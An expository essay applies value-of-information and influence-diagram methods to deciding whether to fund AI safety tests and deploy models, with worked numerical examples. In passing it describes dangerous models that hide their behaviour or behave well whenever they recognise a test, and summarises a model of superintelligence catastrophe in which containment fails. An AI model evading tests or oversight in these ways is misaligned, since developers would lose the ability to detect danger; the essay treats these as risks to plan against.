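# The value of information and option value of AI safety research

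## How safety research can be valuable as information

A company that has trained a new AI model must decide whether to deploy it, either by selling access to the public or by using it internally, without knowing whether it is dangerous. The model might, for instance, help a user build a weapon, or act against its instructions in ways that nobody notices until the harm has happened. Deploying a safe model brings a gain, while deploying a dangerous one may bring a very large loss. Holding the model back avoids the loss but forgoes the gain.

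AI safety research is intended to lower the risk of harm from AI systems. Some of it changes the model itself. Other research only informs the company developing the model, which may then make different decisions. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, measures the benefit of choosing with better knowledge as the *value of information*. A related measure, *option value*, covers the benefit of still being able to choose later.

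In an invented example, a company is deciding whether to deploy a model. Deploying a safe model is worth 100, deploying a dangerous one is worth −1,000, and not deploying is worth 0. Before testing, the company puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 5%. Its test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

### What a research project can do

A research project can make a model safer. Suppose researchers find a training method that halves the chance that a model turns out dangerous. The company still deploys the model as planned, but the expected harm is lower. This is *direct risk reduction*, the amount by which research lowers the probability or severity of harm when the deployment decision stays the same.

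A project can instead reveal whether the model is safe. Safety evaluations, which test what a system can do or tends to do, are work of this kind, as is much of interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Testing a dangerous model doesn't make it any safer, so the harm falls only if the company holds back the models that the test finds dangerous. A reassuring result can also lead a company to deploy a model that it had planned to withhold out of caution, and so gain the benefits of deployment. Deploying carries slightly more risk than withholding the model, so the research would seem harmful if judged by risk alone, even though it led the company to a better decision.

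Research can also create or preserve options for later. A developer can switch off a model that it serves from its own computers, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the model's weights, the numbers set in training that are needed to run it. Engineering work on withdrawing a deployed model, or on releasing it in stages, gives the developer more options later, even though it may not make the model safer and doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

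Many projects provide several of these benefits at once. An interpretability team that finds the mechanism behind a harmful behaviour has shown that the model is dangerous and may also have found how to repair it. The benefits are still worth distinguishing because they depend on different things and affect one another. For example, a warning that arrives three months after release may be very valuable to a company that can withdraw the model, but it is worthless to one that can't. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) studies which changes to a decision problem, including the addition of new actions, raise the value of information. A new action does not always raise it. If engineers had a cheap repair that made any model safe, the company would apply it to every model and have no reason to pay for tests to find out which ones were dangerous.

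### Probabilities, expected value and the worth of a result

The *prior probability* of danger is the company's estimate before a study. The *updated probability* is its estimate after seeing the result, and may be higher or lower. The size of the change depends on how much more or less often dangerous models produce that result than safe ones do. A test that flagged dangerous and safe models equally often would not change the estimate, even if a flag looked alarming.

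A new kind of model has no long record of accidents from which to estimate a frequency, so the prior has to rest partly on judgment. Many statisticians once rejected such priors. In *Decision Analysis*, a memoir of how the field began, Raiffa (2002) recalls colleagues at Columbia University who violently opposed judgmental probabilities, which they thought had no place in science. The statistician Jimmy Savage replied to such critics, "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." Expert judgment can still be overconfident. When Raiffa and colleagues collected estimates from engineers and marketing specialists, mostly at DuPont and Ford, the experts gave ranges that should have contained the true figure half the time but did so about a third of the time. This overconfidence matters for the value of research because a decision-maker who already feels sure will see little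 point in finding out more.

*Expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. It is a way to rank choices, not a forecast. In the invented example, a deployment ends at plus 100 or minus 1,000, never in between. To calculate expected value, the company has to put gains and harms on one scale, which need not be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, describe the director of a clinic who must decide whether to adopt a new drug. The director can measure both the drug's benefit and the cost of further trials in patients cured, and treat unpleasant side effects as a deduction from the cure rate. For catastrophic harm from AI, the conversion is much harder to agree on, so any figure for the value of research is open to the same disagreement.

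The *value of information* is the gain in expected value from making a decision after an observation instead of without it. Vaniver, a writer on the forum LessWrong, describes it more loosely as how much answering a question lets a decision-maker improve the decision. To calculate it before running the study, the company first works out the expected value of its best choice given what it knows now. It then works out the best choice after each result the study might produce, averages the expected values of those choices according to how likely each result is, and subtracts the first figure from that average. Raiffa and Schlaifer distinguished choosing an action after seeing a result from choosing whether to run the experiment at all. Only the second choice requires the analyst to consider results that may never occur.

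A result that doesn't change the original choice has a value of zero. If the company would have deployed the model anyway and the test comes back clean, the company gains nothing from the result. Before the test is run, its value comes from the chance that it will flag the model. That value is an average that must include false alarms, in which the test flags a safe model and the company holds it back and loses the 100. The cost of the study is then subtracted. For a safety evaluation, that cost includes staff, computing time and any losses from delaying a useful product.

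*Perfect information* would remove the uncertainty altogether. The *expected value of perfect information* is what it would be worth to learn the true state before deciding, and it is an upper limit on the value of any study of that state. Real tests give *imperfect information* because they miss some dangerous models and flag some safe ones. The limit is usually easier to calculate than the value of a real test. If a proposed study costs more than the limit, the company can reject it as a source of information without working out how accurate it is. A project that also makes the model safer, or adds a way to withdraw it, may be worth more than the limit, which covers only the value of what the company learns.

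An *irreversible decision* is one that the decision-maker cannot undo, or can undo only with great difficulty or expense, once its consequences are known. Publishing a model's weights is almost irreversible, whereas a company that holds a model back for a month can usually release it the month after. This difference is the source of *option value*, the value of keeping a later choice open so that it can be made with better information. Economists developed the theory for irreversible investments such as factories and dams. Delaying deployment leaves users without the model in the meantime, and it has option value only if there is something to learn while waiting. If a company delays for six months, runs no tests and gets no news from elsewhere, it will face the same choice with the same knowledge.

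### When information has value

For a single decision-maker, information has value only if three conditions hold.

Safety research has value as information only if the decision-maker is uncertain about something that matters to the choice. If a company deciding whether to deploy a model already knew that the model was safe, or that it was dangerous, testing its safety would add nothing. Resolving other uncertainties would not help the company decide. For example, a study might settle a long scientific argument about how a model represents grammar but leave the company just as unsure whether to deploy it.

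Research is valuable as information for a decision only if some possible result would change the best action. Doctors follow this rule when they skip a test because the patient would get the same treatment either way. The test in the invented example meets this condition because deploying is the better choice at the prior of 5% but the worse one after a flag. If a weaker test's most alarming result raised the probability of danger only from 5% to 6%, deploying would still be the better choice. That test would be worthless for this decision, even though it provides evidence about danger. Two weak tests may still be worth something together if bad results on both would be enough to change the choice.

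The decision-maker must also be able to take the better action in time. An evaluation fails this condition if it finishes a week after the weights are public, or if it finishes in time but the company is already bound by contract to deliver the model. A faster test can therefore be worth more than a more accurate one. Research that preserves the option to withdraw a model can also give value to tests that would otherwise come too late.

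The conditions apply to a particular decision. A result that comes too late for one model may still be in time for its successor or for a regulator, so anyone who calls a study worthless has to say for whom and for which decision. The conditions also assume that the decision-maker acts on what the evidence supports. A company that would deploy its model whatever the test showed gets no value from the test, even if a warning should have stopped the release.

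### Origins

The mathematics came out of a disagreement about what statistics is for. In the 1950s Howard Raiffa taught the standard course at Columbia, which covered hypothesis tests and confidence intervals, and came to think the material on inference was largely irrelevant to making decisions. Raiffa then moved to Harvard and met Robert Schlaifer, a scholar of classical Greek. The business school had told Schlaifer to teach statistics after its only statistician retired. Schlaifer had read the classic works without guidance and concluded that uncertainty should be studied together with the decision the study is meant to inform. Raiffa gave Schlaifer private lessons in mathematics, and the two published their book in 1961.

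Value-of-information analysis deals with choices in which the state of the world is uncertain and an experiment can provide some information about it. Raiffa taught students to draw such problems as a tree with four moves: the decision-maker chooses an experiment, sees the outcome, picks an action, and learns the true state. A developer makes the same four moves when it chooses a safety test, reads the result, deploys or withholds the model, and later discovers what the model was really like, though a developer that withholds the model may never find out.

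Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that in most statistical practice people considered consequences in name only and treated the figures .05 and .95 with superstitious awe. The complaint also applies to AI, where no general threshold can settle whether a 5% chance of danger is small. That depends on how much harm the danger would do and what deployment would gain. Raiffa and Schlaifer did not think calculation should replace judgment. Someone must first use intuition to choose which courses of action to compare, and formal analysis is for the parts of the problem where the decision-maker expects it to be worth the effort.

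The 1961 book defined the value of perfect information and of the imperfect information that a sample gives. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, wrote a short paper on the subject in 1966, "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard criticized the habit of borrowing Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures information from probabilities alone, because a decision-maker also needs to consider consequences. By Shannon's measure, if a person is as likely to lose everything on the stock market as to have whale steak for supper, news of either event carries the same information.

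The paper's example is a company bidding for a contract without knowing what the job will cost it or what the lowest rival bid will be. Howard assumed that the cost was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. The best bid then has an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who offers, for a fee, to reveal one of the unknowns. Learning the cost would add only 1/96 to the expected profit. Learning the rival bid would add 27/96, although its range is only twice as wide, because the company could then win by bidding just under it. Knowing its own cost only helps the company avoid contracts that would lose money. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains.

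Both findings apply to safety research. The value of resolving an uncertainty about a model depends on how much control over the outcome the answer gives, so the largest uncertainty may not be the one most worth resolving. A funder who values studies one at a time can misjudge their combined value. Howard compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, an ideal that no real engine reaches but that engineers measure real ones against. He thought the theory applied as much to founding a research laboratory as to testing light bulbs.

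Half a century later, Barrett's *Value of GCR Information* (2017) applied the idea to global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could seriously harm or destroy civilisation worldwide. In the worked example, which covers asteroids, comets and nuclear war, Barrett measures success by risk reduction per dollar to avoid putting a price on lives. AI appears only in a list of possible future risks.

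### Is research undervalued?

Barrett began by asking how much money should go to measures that reduce a risk directly and how much to research that informs the choice of measures. An AI safety funder faces a similar question when one team proposes a training method that makes models less likely to be dangerous and another proposes a better test for telling which models are dangerous. If the funder scores both proposals by how much they reduce harm with the deployment decision held fixed, the test scores zero by definition, however good it is.

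Whether that score undervalues the test in practice still has to be settled. The missing value could be large, or it could be close to nothing if the test rarely produces a result strong enough to change the choice, if developers ignore the results, or if a cheaper source would have shown the same thing in time. Barrett points out that there is no single well-funded actor whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk cost-effectively. There are many decision-makers with limited budgets and competing objectives, so a finding that would sway one of them may not sway the rest.

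A funder can also make the opposite mistake and overvalue the research. Someone who estimates how much a programme of evaluations will reduce the chance of catastrophe has probably already assumed that developers will hold back the models that fail. Adding a value of information to that estimate would count the same avoided disasters twice.

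## Drawing the decision as an influence diagram

Both mistakes are easier to avoid if the analyst draws the decision before scoring the research. An *influence diagram* is a graph of decisions, uncertain events and payoffs that shows what the decision-maker knows at each decision. Analysts first used such diagrams to value information. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011) describes how a group at Stanford Research Institute drew them in 1973 for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The group modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to see whether intelligence work deserved more resources, and tried to measure the value of the agency's information.

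### Nodes and arrows

In an influence diagram, rectangles are decision nodes, ovals are chance nodes (uncertain events) and diamonds are utility nodes (payoffs). An arrow into a chance node means that the event's probabilities depend on the node at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a utility node means that the payoff depends on the node at the tail. An arrow into a decision node, called an *information arrow*, means that the decision-maker will know the value of the node at the tail before choosing.

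An information arrow shows what a person will know when making a decision. People often misread these arrows, and Shachter warns in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* that they do not show what a decision "depends upon" and that the diagram is not a flow chart. In one of Shachter's examples, a person sees a weather forecast before choosing a holiday activity. An arrow runs from the forecast to the choice, but none runs from the weather to the choice, although the weather matters more. Adding an arrow from the weather would give the person perfect information about it, while deleting the forecast's arrow would mean choosing without seeing the forecast. The value of the forecast is the difference in expected value between the best plan with its arrow and the best plan without it.

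Arrows between uncertain events should run from cause to effect if the analyst wants to know what an intervention would do. Shachter compares a diagram in which the fuel level in a tank determines the reading on a gauge with one in which the arrow is reversed. Both can represent the same probabilities, but only the first correctly shows that tampering with the gauge doesn't change the fuel level. A developer that trains a model on the questions of a safety test may be doing something similar, because the score can improve while the danger stays the same.

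O'Reilly's *Influence Diagrams* gives three rules for drawing a diagram: no loops, one measure of value and no forgetting. The last means that a decision-maker remembers every earlier decision and observation, so the analyst can leave out the arrows for remembered facts. But organisations do forget. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2000) gives the example of a breeder who keeps no records for individual pigs. A vet tests the pigs for disease every month, but has only the current result when deciding whether to treat one. A company whose release committee never sees the results of earlier safety tests has the same problem. Limited-memory influence diagrams (LIMIDs) handle such cases by showing every information arrow. They can also represent colleagues who are unaware of each other's decisions (Khaled, Hansen and Yuan, 2013, *Solving Limited-Memory Influence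 Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*).

### Building a four-stage diagram

The analyst starts by naming the decision-maker, because only that party's choices belong in rectangles. In Shachter's example of a screening test for a disease, treatment is a decision for the patient but an uncertain event for the clinic that offers the test, because the patient will choose it. Similarly, a foundation that pays for a safety evaluation would have to draw the company's release decision as a chance node. In the diagram below, one company both funds the study and releases the model.

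The next step is to list the actions available at each point. The company can fund a safety study or not. After seeing the result, it can deploy the model fully, restrict it (for example, by selling access only to vetted customers) or halt the release. Once the model is in use, the company can keep it available or withdraw it.

The analyst then defines the uncertain state, which should be something the release decision cannot change. "Whether the model would cause a disaster if deployed" is a better definition than "whether the model causes a disaster", because halting the release would prevent the disaster. Shachter makes the same point about a patient, who cannot know before choosing a treatment whether she will recover, because recovery depends on the treatment. In the invented example, the state is either safe or dangerous, with a 5% prior probability of danger.

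Observations come next, each with an arrow from the state, because dangerous and safe models produce different results. In the invented example, the test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Each observation also has an arrow from the decision that makes it possible. If the company does not fund the study, the result takes the value "not available". This is standard but makes the diagram larger. Bielza and colleagues give a nuclear reactor construction problem that has 21 possible sequences of events when drawn as a tree and 144 when made to fit an influence diagram.

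The analyst next assigns payoffs, all on one scale. The invented payoffs are 100 for deploying a safe model, −1,000 for deploying a dangerous one and 0 for not deploying, so the analyst would have to add others for a restricted release and for a dangerous model that the company withdraws before it has done its full damage. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a mechanical way to place utility nodes in a causal diagram. The analyst creates a utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own, then draws arrows into that node from the variable and its direct effects.

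Finally, the analyst marks what the company knows at each decision. The whole diagram then has eight nodes.

| Node | Kind | Possible values | Arrows in from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the study? | Decision | Yes, no | None |
| True state | Chance | Safe, dangerous | None |
| Study result | Chance | Flag, clean, not available | Fund the study?; True state |
| Release | Decision | Deploy, restrict, halt | Fund the study?; Study result |
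| Reports from use | Chance | Trouble, no trouble, not available | True state; Release |
| Continue? | Decision | Continue, withdraw | Fund the study?; Study result; Release; Reports from use |
| Cost of study | Utility | An amount | Fund the study? |
| Outcome | Utility | An amount | True state; Release; Continue? |

The diagram has no arrow from the true state to any decision, because the company never observes that state directly. It also has no arrow from the funding decision to the true state, so this study can inform the company without making the model safer.

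### Solving the diagram backwards

The company first decides whether to fund a study, but the analyst works out that decision last because the study's value depends on what the company will do with the result. The value of deploying the model, in turn, depends on whether the company would withdraw it if things went wrong.

The analyst therefore begins with the choice to continue or withdraw. By then the company knows whether it funded the study, what the study found, how it released the model and what users have reported. For each combination of these facts, the analyst updates the probability of danger, calculates the expected value of each action and records the action with the higher value. The resulting list is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every situation the company might face.

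Nilsson and Lauritzen's method then turns the solved decision into a chance node that follows the policy. The company's later behaviour is now predictable, so the analyst can move back to the release decision and compare deploying, restricting and halting after each possible study result. Deploying may look better than in a one-stage model, because the company would withdraw the system if it caused trouble in use. Once the release decision has a policy too, only the funding decision remains. The study's value, before subtracting its cost, is the expected value with the study minus the expected value without it.

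In the reactor problem, a numerical example of the method, an electricity company can build a conventional reactor, with an expected profit of $7.76 billion, or an advanced one, which would earn more if it worked but is more likely to have an accident. Without further information, the advanced reactor has an expected profit of $5.50 billion, so the company would build the conventional one. The company can spend $1 billion to test the advanced reactor's components before deciding.

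Working backwards from the final outcomes, the analyst finds that an excellent test result would raise the advanced reactor's expected profit to $10.04 billion, enough for the company to choose it. A good result would lower that profit to about $0.6 billion, because a reactor that is going to work usually gets an excellent result. After a bad result, the regulator would refuse a licence. The company would therefore build the conventional reactor after a good or bad result. An excellent result has a 60% probability, so the expected profit with the test, before subtracting its cost, is $9.13 billion. This is $1.37 billion more than the $7.76 billion expected without the test, so the company should pay the $1 billion that the test costs. The calculation for a safety test has the same form.

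This method needs a single number for every probability and payoff, but for a new AI model, many of those numbers are guesses. An analyst who puts the probability of danger at 5% may not be surprised if a better-informed estimate is 1% or 15%, and may be just as unsure what share of dangerous models the test catches. Using the average of each guess can give the wrong answer when one unknown affects several parts of the diagram. For example, a model that is good at hiding its behaviour may be more likely both to pass the study and to avoid suspicion in early use, so multiplying the two average failure rates would understate the chance that both safeguards fail.

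Monte Carlo simulation handles this by drawing a value for every uncertain parameter, evaluating a plan with those values, and repeating this thousands of times. The average estimates the plan's expected value, and the spread shows how much the answer depends on the guesses. The analyst has to compare the same fixed plans across all the draws. Solving the diagram again for each draw and averaging the best results would assume that the company knows parameters it doesn't, and so would overstate what it can achieve. Simulation also helps with quantities that can take any value, such as the amount of damage, for which an exact solution often requires difficult integrals. Bielza and colleagues cite a simulation method that valued a financial option with 30 successive decisions.

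### Which observations could matter

Before estimating any numbers, an analyst can check whether an observation could have any value. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* that a test using only the diagram's arrows can determine this for diagrams with several decisions.

To test an information arrow, such as the one from the study result to the release decision, the analyst supposes that the company already knows everything else with an arrow into that decision, as well as the action it is about to take. If the observation could then reveal nothing more about any payoff that the decision affects, the analyst deletes the arrow. The analyst checks this with d-separation, a standard set of graph rules for tracing which nodes could still be statistically related. Deleting one arrow can make another removable,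 so the analyst repeats the check until no more arrows can be deleted. The order of deletion doesn't affect the final diagram.

Nilsson and Lauritzen proved that if the arrow has been removed, the observation has no value for that decision, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Van Merwijk and colleagues later proved that if the arrow remains, the observation has positive value for at least one set of probabilities and payoffs.

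In the four-stage diagram, the arrow from the study result to the release decision stays because the result is evidence about the true state, which affects the outcome. The arrow from the result to the withdrawal decision also stays, because reports from the model's use leave some doubt about whether it is dangerous. A study of how the model represents grammar would lose its arrow if grammar were unrelated to danger.

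Repeating the check matters when one decision only prepares for another. Suppose the company would use a study to choose which usage statistics to collect, then look at those statistics before deciding whether to withdraw the model. If the statistics are unrelated to danger, the analyst deletes their arrow to the withdrawal decision. The choice of statistics then has no effect on any payoff, so the analyst also deletes the study's arrow to that choice.

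The theorem applies only if the observation is a chance node that the decision cannot affect and the diagram is *soluble*, which means that the analyst can find the best policy for each decision without knowing the policies for earlier decisions. Perfect memory guarantees solubility. The pig breeder's diagram is not soluble because the meaning of this month's test depends on how the vet treated the pigs in earlier months, which nobody recorded. Van Merwijk and colleagues also exclude the value of remembering one's own past decisions, for which the theorem's test can give the wrong answer. For example, a company that has settled its first choice in advance doesn't need a reminder of what it chose.

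The graphical test can rule out a useless study, but it cannot justify paying for a study because it does not measure how large the value is. In the paper's simplest case, a decision-maker has to match a random bit, and seeing the bit raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1. The researchers could choose numbers that made the observation valuable, but a safety funder has to use the numbers that apply to the actual decision. The weak safety test described earlier, which could raise the probability of danger only from 5% to 6%, would keep its arrow in the diagram even though it is worth nothing.

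Van Merwijk and colleagues studied the incentives of AI agents, such as whether an agent that receives orders from a human has reason to pay attention to them. This section applies the theorem to a company's managers instead. This is mathematically valid because the theorem assumes only that the decision-maker picks the policy with the highest expected value, though real managers may not.

### Existing models of AI risk

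An early attempt to draw AI risk in this way is Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). It covers scenarios in which an AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans, gains a decisive advantage over humanity and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. The model combines an influence diagram with a *fault tree*, which shows how smaller failures combine to produce a large one. A catastrophe requires six conditions:

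- such a superintelligence is possible
- humans build the AI that starts the process
- containment fails
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely

Five interventions appear as decision nodes: having boards review risky research, encouraging safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using some AIs to restrain others.

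Barrett and Baum gave the events no probabilities. Many of the parameters were highly uncertain, and they judged that estimating them rigorously would take a great deal of research beyond the scope of the paper. They were also unsure of the model's structure at two points, where they could not say whether every safety measure had to fail for the AI's goals to be unsafe, or whether one failure would be enough. If four measures each had an even chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of unsafe goals would be 1 in 16 if all four had to fail and 15 in 16 if one failure were enough. Barrett and Baum proposed assigning a probability to each possibility, and said further research on the question would be valuable.

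Ten years later, analysts still disagree about which method to use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts that considered misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some risks of losing control of AI. It found no consensus on whether fault trees, influence diagrams or other structures suit particular AI risks best. One of the two leading proposals it compares uses Monte Carlo simulation to turn experts' estimates into a range for annual damage. The other uses a Bayesian network, which is in effect an influence diagram without decisions or payoffs. Analysts can use it to estimate a risk, but they have to add decisions and payoffs to estimate the value of learning more.

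Most current models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Analysts cannot check the forecasts of catastrophe against a record, because the catastrophes have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. Even if the models give different estimates of a risk, the same precaution may be best in all of them, which can be enough for a decision.

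They also think that building a model is useful before anyone puts numbers into it, because it exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence. Bielza and colleagues describe a supporting case in which experts helped build an influence diagram for treating jaundice in newborns at a large hospital in Madrid. The first version had 12 decisions, one for each six-hour period. Grouping treatments the way doctors already thought about them reduced these to five. The use of aggressive treatments fell sharply, mostly because of what the experts learned while building the diagram rather than the answers it produced. An AI developer could start the same way, with a few decisions that managers recognise.

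### Errors in the drawing

A wrong assumption about structure can go unnoticed in a mathematical model for years. Shachter describes a standard 1956 model of contract bidding in which a company that knew its own bid could learn nothing more about a contract's value from its rivals' bids. In fact, a company that outbids everyone else has reason to suspect that it overestimated the value. Oil companies overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast before three analysts found the mistake in 1971. Four errors are particularly likely to distort estimates of the value of safety research.

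An analyst may mistakenly connect research only to the risk. In Barrett and Baum's model, the arrows from "Encourage Safety" lead to the failure of attempts to make an AI's goals safe. That suits a map of how catastrophe might happen, but the model has no node for research findings and no later decision that could use them, so anyone who used it to value research would count only direct risk reduction. The model's review boards would need to judge correctly which projects are dangerous, and research could help them. The analyst can detect the error by following the arrows out of the research node and looking for a path through a result to a decision. Some projects need both that path and an arrow to the true state. For these, the analyst can separate the two benefits by holding the release decision fixed, which leaves only the direct risk reduction.

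A result may also arrive after the decision it should inform, which is easy to miss because the diagram doesn't show dates. Shachter sorts uncertain events into "decision windows" according to the first decision made after observing them. An analyst can do the same by writing on the diagram the date the result will be ready and the date the company will commit to a release. If the result will be ready only after the company commits, the analyst must delete the arrow from the result to the release decision but can keep its arrow to the withdrawal decision.

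Another error is to include a halt option that the decision-maker can't exercise. If a contract obliges the company to deliver the model, or if the safety team can recommend a halt but not order one, "halt" doesn't belong among that decision-maker's actions. For each action, the analyst should be able to name who has the authority to take it and the last date they could take it. If someone else has the authority to halt, the halt becomes a chance node, and its probability must account for the chance that this person ignores the warning. Solving the diagram again without the halt option shows how much of the study's value depended on it.

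Finally, an analyst may treat correlated tests as independent. Shachter's example is a security system with two sensors that share a power supply, so a single fault can disable both. Two safety tests may likewise share a weakness, such as missing a dangerous model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. With the invented figures, one clean result lowers the probability of danger from 5% to about 1.2%. A second clean result from an independent test of the same accuracy would lower it to about 0.26%. If the second test always gave the same result as the first, the probability would stay at about 1.2%.

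To check for this error, the analyst can imagine a model known to be dangerous and ask whether the second test would be more likely to miss the danger if the first had missed it. If so, the diagram needs a node for the shared cause, with arrows to both test results. Jackson and colleagues found that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, an assumption they say is rarely justified. Ten parameters have 45 possible pairwise correlations, so modelling them all is seldom practical, and the analyst may do better with a smaller diagram.

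## Calculating what a test result is worth

Once the diagram's arrows are correct, the analyst can add numbers. The simplest useful case has one test and one release decision, with no option to restrict the release or withdraw the model later. The running example fits this case. Its invented payoffs are 100 for deploying a safe model, −1,000 for deploying a dangerous one and 0 for withholding. Its test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

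### The formulas

Write P(s) for the probability of state s, which is either safe or dangerous, and U(a, s) for the payoff of action a in that state. A company that gets no further information averages each action's payoffs over the states and picks the action with the highest average:

V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

A company with perfect information learns the state first and then picks the best action for it. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average payoff of doing this, minus what the company could have expected anyway:

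EVPI = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ U(a, s) − V₀

The two terms differ only in the order of the steps. Without information, the company averages each option's payoff over the possible states of the world and then chooses the best option, whereas perfect information lets it choose the best option for each state before averaging.

A real test gives a result x instead of the state itself, so the company acts on P(s | x), the updated probability of each state. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) averages over the possible results:

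EVSI = Σₓ P(x) × maxₐ [Σₛ P(s | x) × U(a, s)] − V₀

Health economists use the same formulas to decide which medical research to fund. Iskandar (2026) sets them out in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* and subtracts the cost of the study from the EVSI to get the "expected net benefit of sampling".

### The example at two priors

At a 5% prior probability of danger, deploying the model has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Withholding it is worth 0, so the company would deploy. With perfect information, the company would deploy only if the model were safe, for an expected value of 0.95 × 100 = 95. Perfect information is therefore worth 95 − 45 = 50.

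If the company runs the test, it deploys the model after a clean result and withholds it after a flag. A flag raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 30%, so deploying it would have an expected value of about −226. The table shows the four possible outcomes for priors of 5% and 10%.

| Model | Result | Action | Payoff | Probability (5% prior) | Contribution (5% prior) | Probability (10% prior) | Contribution (10% prior) |
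|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Clean | Deploy | 100 | 85.5% | 85.5 | 81% | 81 |
| Safe | Flag | Withhold | 0 | 9.5% | 0 | 9% | 0 |
| Dangerous | Clean | Deploy | −1,000 | 1% | −10 | 2% | −20 |
| Dangerous | Flag | Withhold | 0 | 4% | 0 | 8% | 0 |
| Total | | | | 100% | 75.5 | 100% | 61 |

At the 5% prior, the company expects 75.5 with the test and 45 without it, so the test is worth 30.5. The analyst can check this by looking only at the flags, because only a flag changes the company's decision. Flags on dangerous models save 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 and false alarms lose 0.095 × 100 = 9.5, which leaves 30.5. The test also cuts the chance that the company deploys a dangerous model from 5% to 1%.

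If the prior probability that the model is dangerous is 10%, deploying without a test has an expected value of 90 − 100 = −10, so the company would withhold the model and get 0. Perfect information is worth 90, because the company could deploy in the 90% of cases where the model is safe. The test is worth 61, but using it raises the chance of deploying a dangerous model from 0 to 2%.

Both results are correct. At 5% the company would have deployed without the test, so the test changes its decision only if the model fails. At 10% it would have held back, and now deploys if the model passes. This brings an expected gain of 81 from safe models and an expected loss of 20 from dangerous ones that pass. A critic who thinks that gain doesn't justify a 2% chance of disaster is disagreeing with the payoffs. At the 10% prior, the test would stop being worthwhile only if the loss from a disaster exceeded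 4,050.

### When a result can change the action

If p is the probability of danger, deploying is worth 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p. This is zero when p is 1/11, or about 9.1%. The company should deploy the model if p is below that threshold and withhold it if p is above. For any gain G and disaster cost C, the threshold is G / (G + C).

A company can therefore be right to deploy a model that it has not shown to be safe. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. Letting an AI make every kind of decision is reasonable only for a person who believes its values are almost perfectly aligned with their own, but letting it make particular kinds of decision can be reasonable even when its values differ significantly. The threshold for deployment also depends on how the model is used. If the worst a model could do in some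 limited role were a loss of 100 instead of 1,000, the company could deploy it there at any probability of danger below one half.

Odds make it easier to find the priors at which the test matters. The threshold of 1/11 is odds of 1 to 10. A result multiplies the odds of danger by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. The ratio is 80/10 = 8 for a flag and 20/90, or about 0.22, for a clean result.

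The test is worth nothing if the starting probability is below about 1.2% or above about 31%, because the result would not change the company's decision. A flag pushes the odds past 1 to 10 only if they start above 1 to 80, a probability of 1/81. Below that, the company should deploy even a flagged model, because more than 10 in 11 flags would be false alarms. A clean result brings the odds below 1 to 10 only if they start below 9 to 20, a probability of 9/29. Above that, the company should withhold even a model that passes.

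Inside the range, the test's value is 810p − 10 up to the threshold and 90 − 290p above it. It peaks at about 64 at the threshold, a prior of 1/11, where the company is indifferent between deploying and withholding. The value of perfect information peaks at the same prior, at about 91.

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove in general that information has no value if one action stays best after every possible result, and has a positive value otherwise. They also show that its value is at most a constant times the average distance between the decision-maker's belief after a result and the range of beliefs for which the original choice is still best. Even a dramatic result therefore adds little if it is very rare, as does a common result that moves the belief only just outside that range.

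### Subtracting the cost

Suppose the test costs 20, another invented figure, including any loss from delaying the release. Its net value is then 10.5 at the 5% prior and 41 at the 10% prior. The range of priors at which the test is worth running shrinks to about 3.7–24%.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a proposed scheme for funding trials of AI inside companies, recommends against a pilot whose EVSI is below its cost unless someone states an independent reason for running it. The EVSI must also be for a specific experiment. For example, a "shadow run", in which the AI system works alongside the existing process but nobody acts on its output, shows how often the system makes mistakes but not how much money it would make. Its EVSI for estimating profit is therefore zero, although a company might still fund it to learn about risk.

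### Comparing two tests

A funder can sometimes tell which of two tests is better without first settling on a prior or on how bad a disaster would be. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls one experiment more informative than another if any decision-maker, whatever is at stake, could use it to achieve everything the other allows.

*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) proves that one test is worth at least as much as another to every decision-maker exactly when the second is a garbled copy of the first. Someone with only the first test's results could then reproduce the second's by scrambling them at random, without knowing the true state. Blackwell's first paper proved this for two states and left the general case open. Other mathematicians then settled it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed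 that restriction.

Suppose a clerk mistakenly records a random quarter of the running example's flags as clean. The test then flags 60% of dangerous models and 7.5% of safe ones. At the 5% prior, its value falls from 30.5 to 22.9. With these errors, the test can't be worth more than the original under any prior or payoffs.

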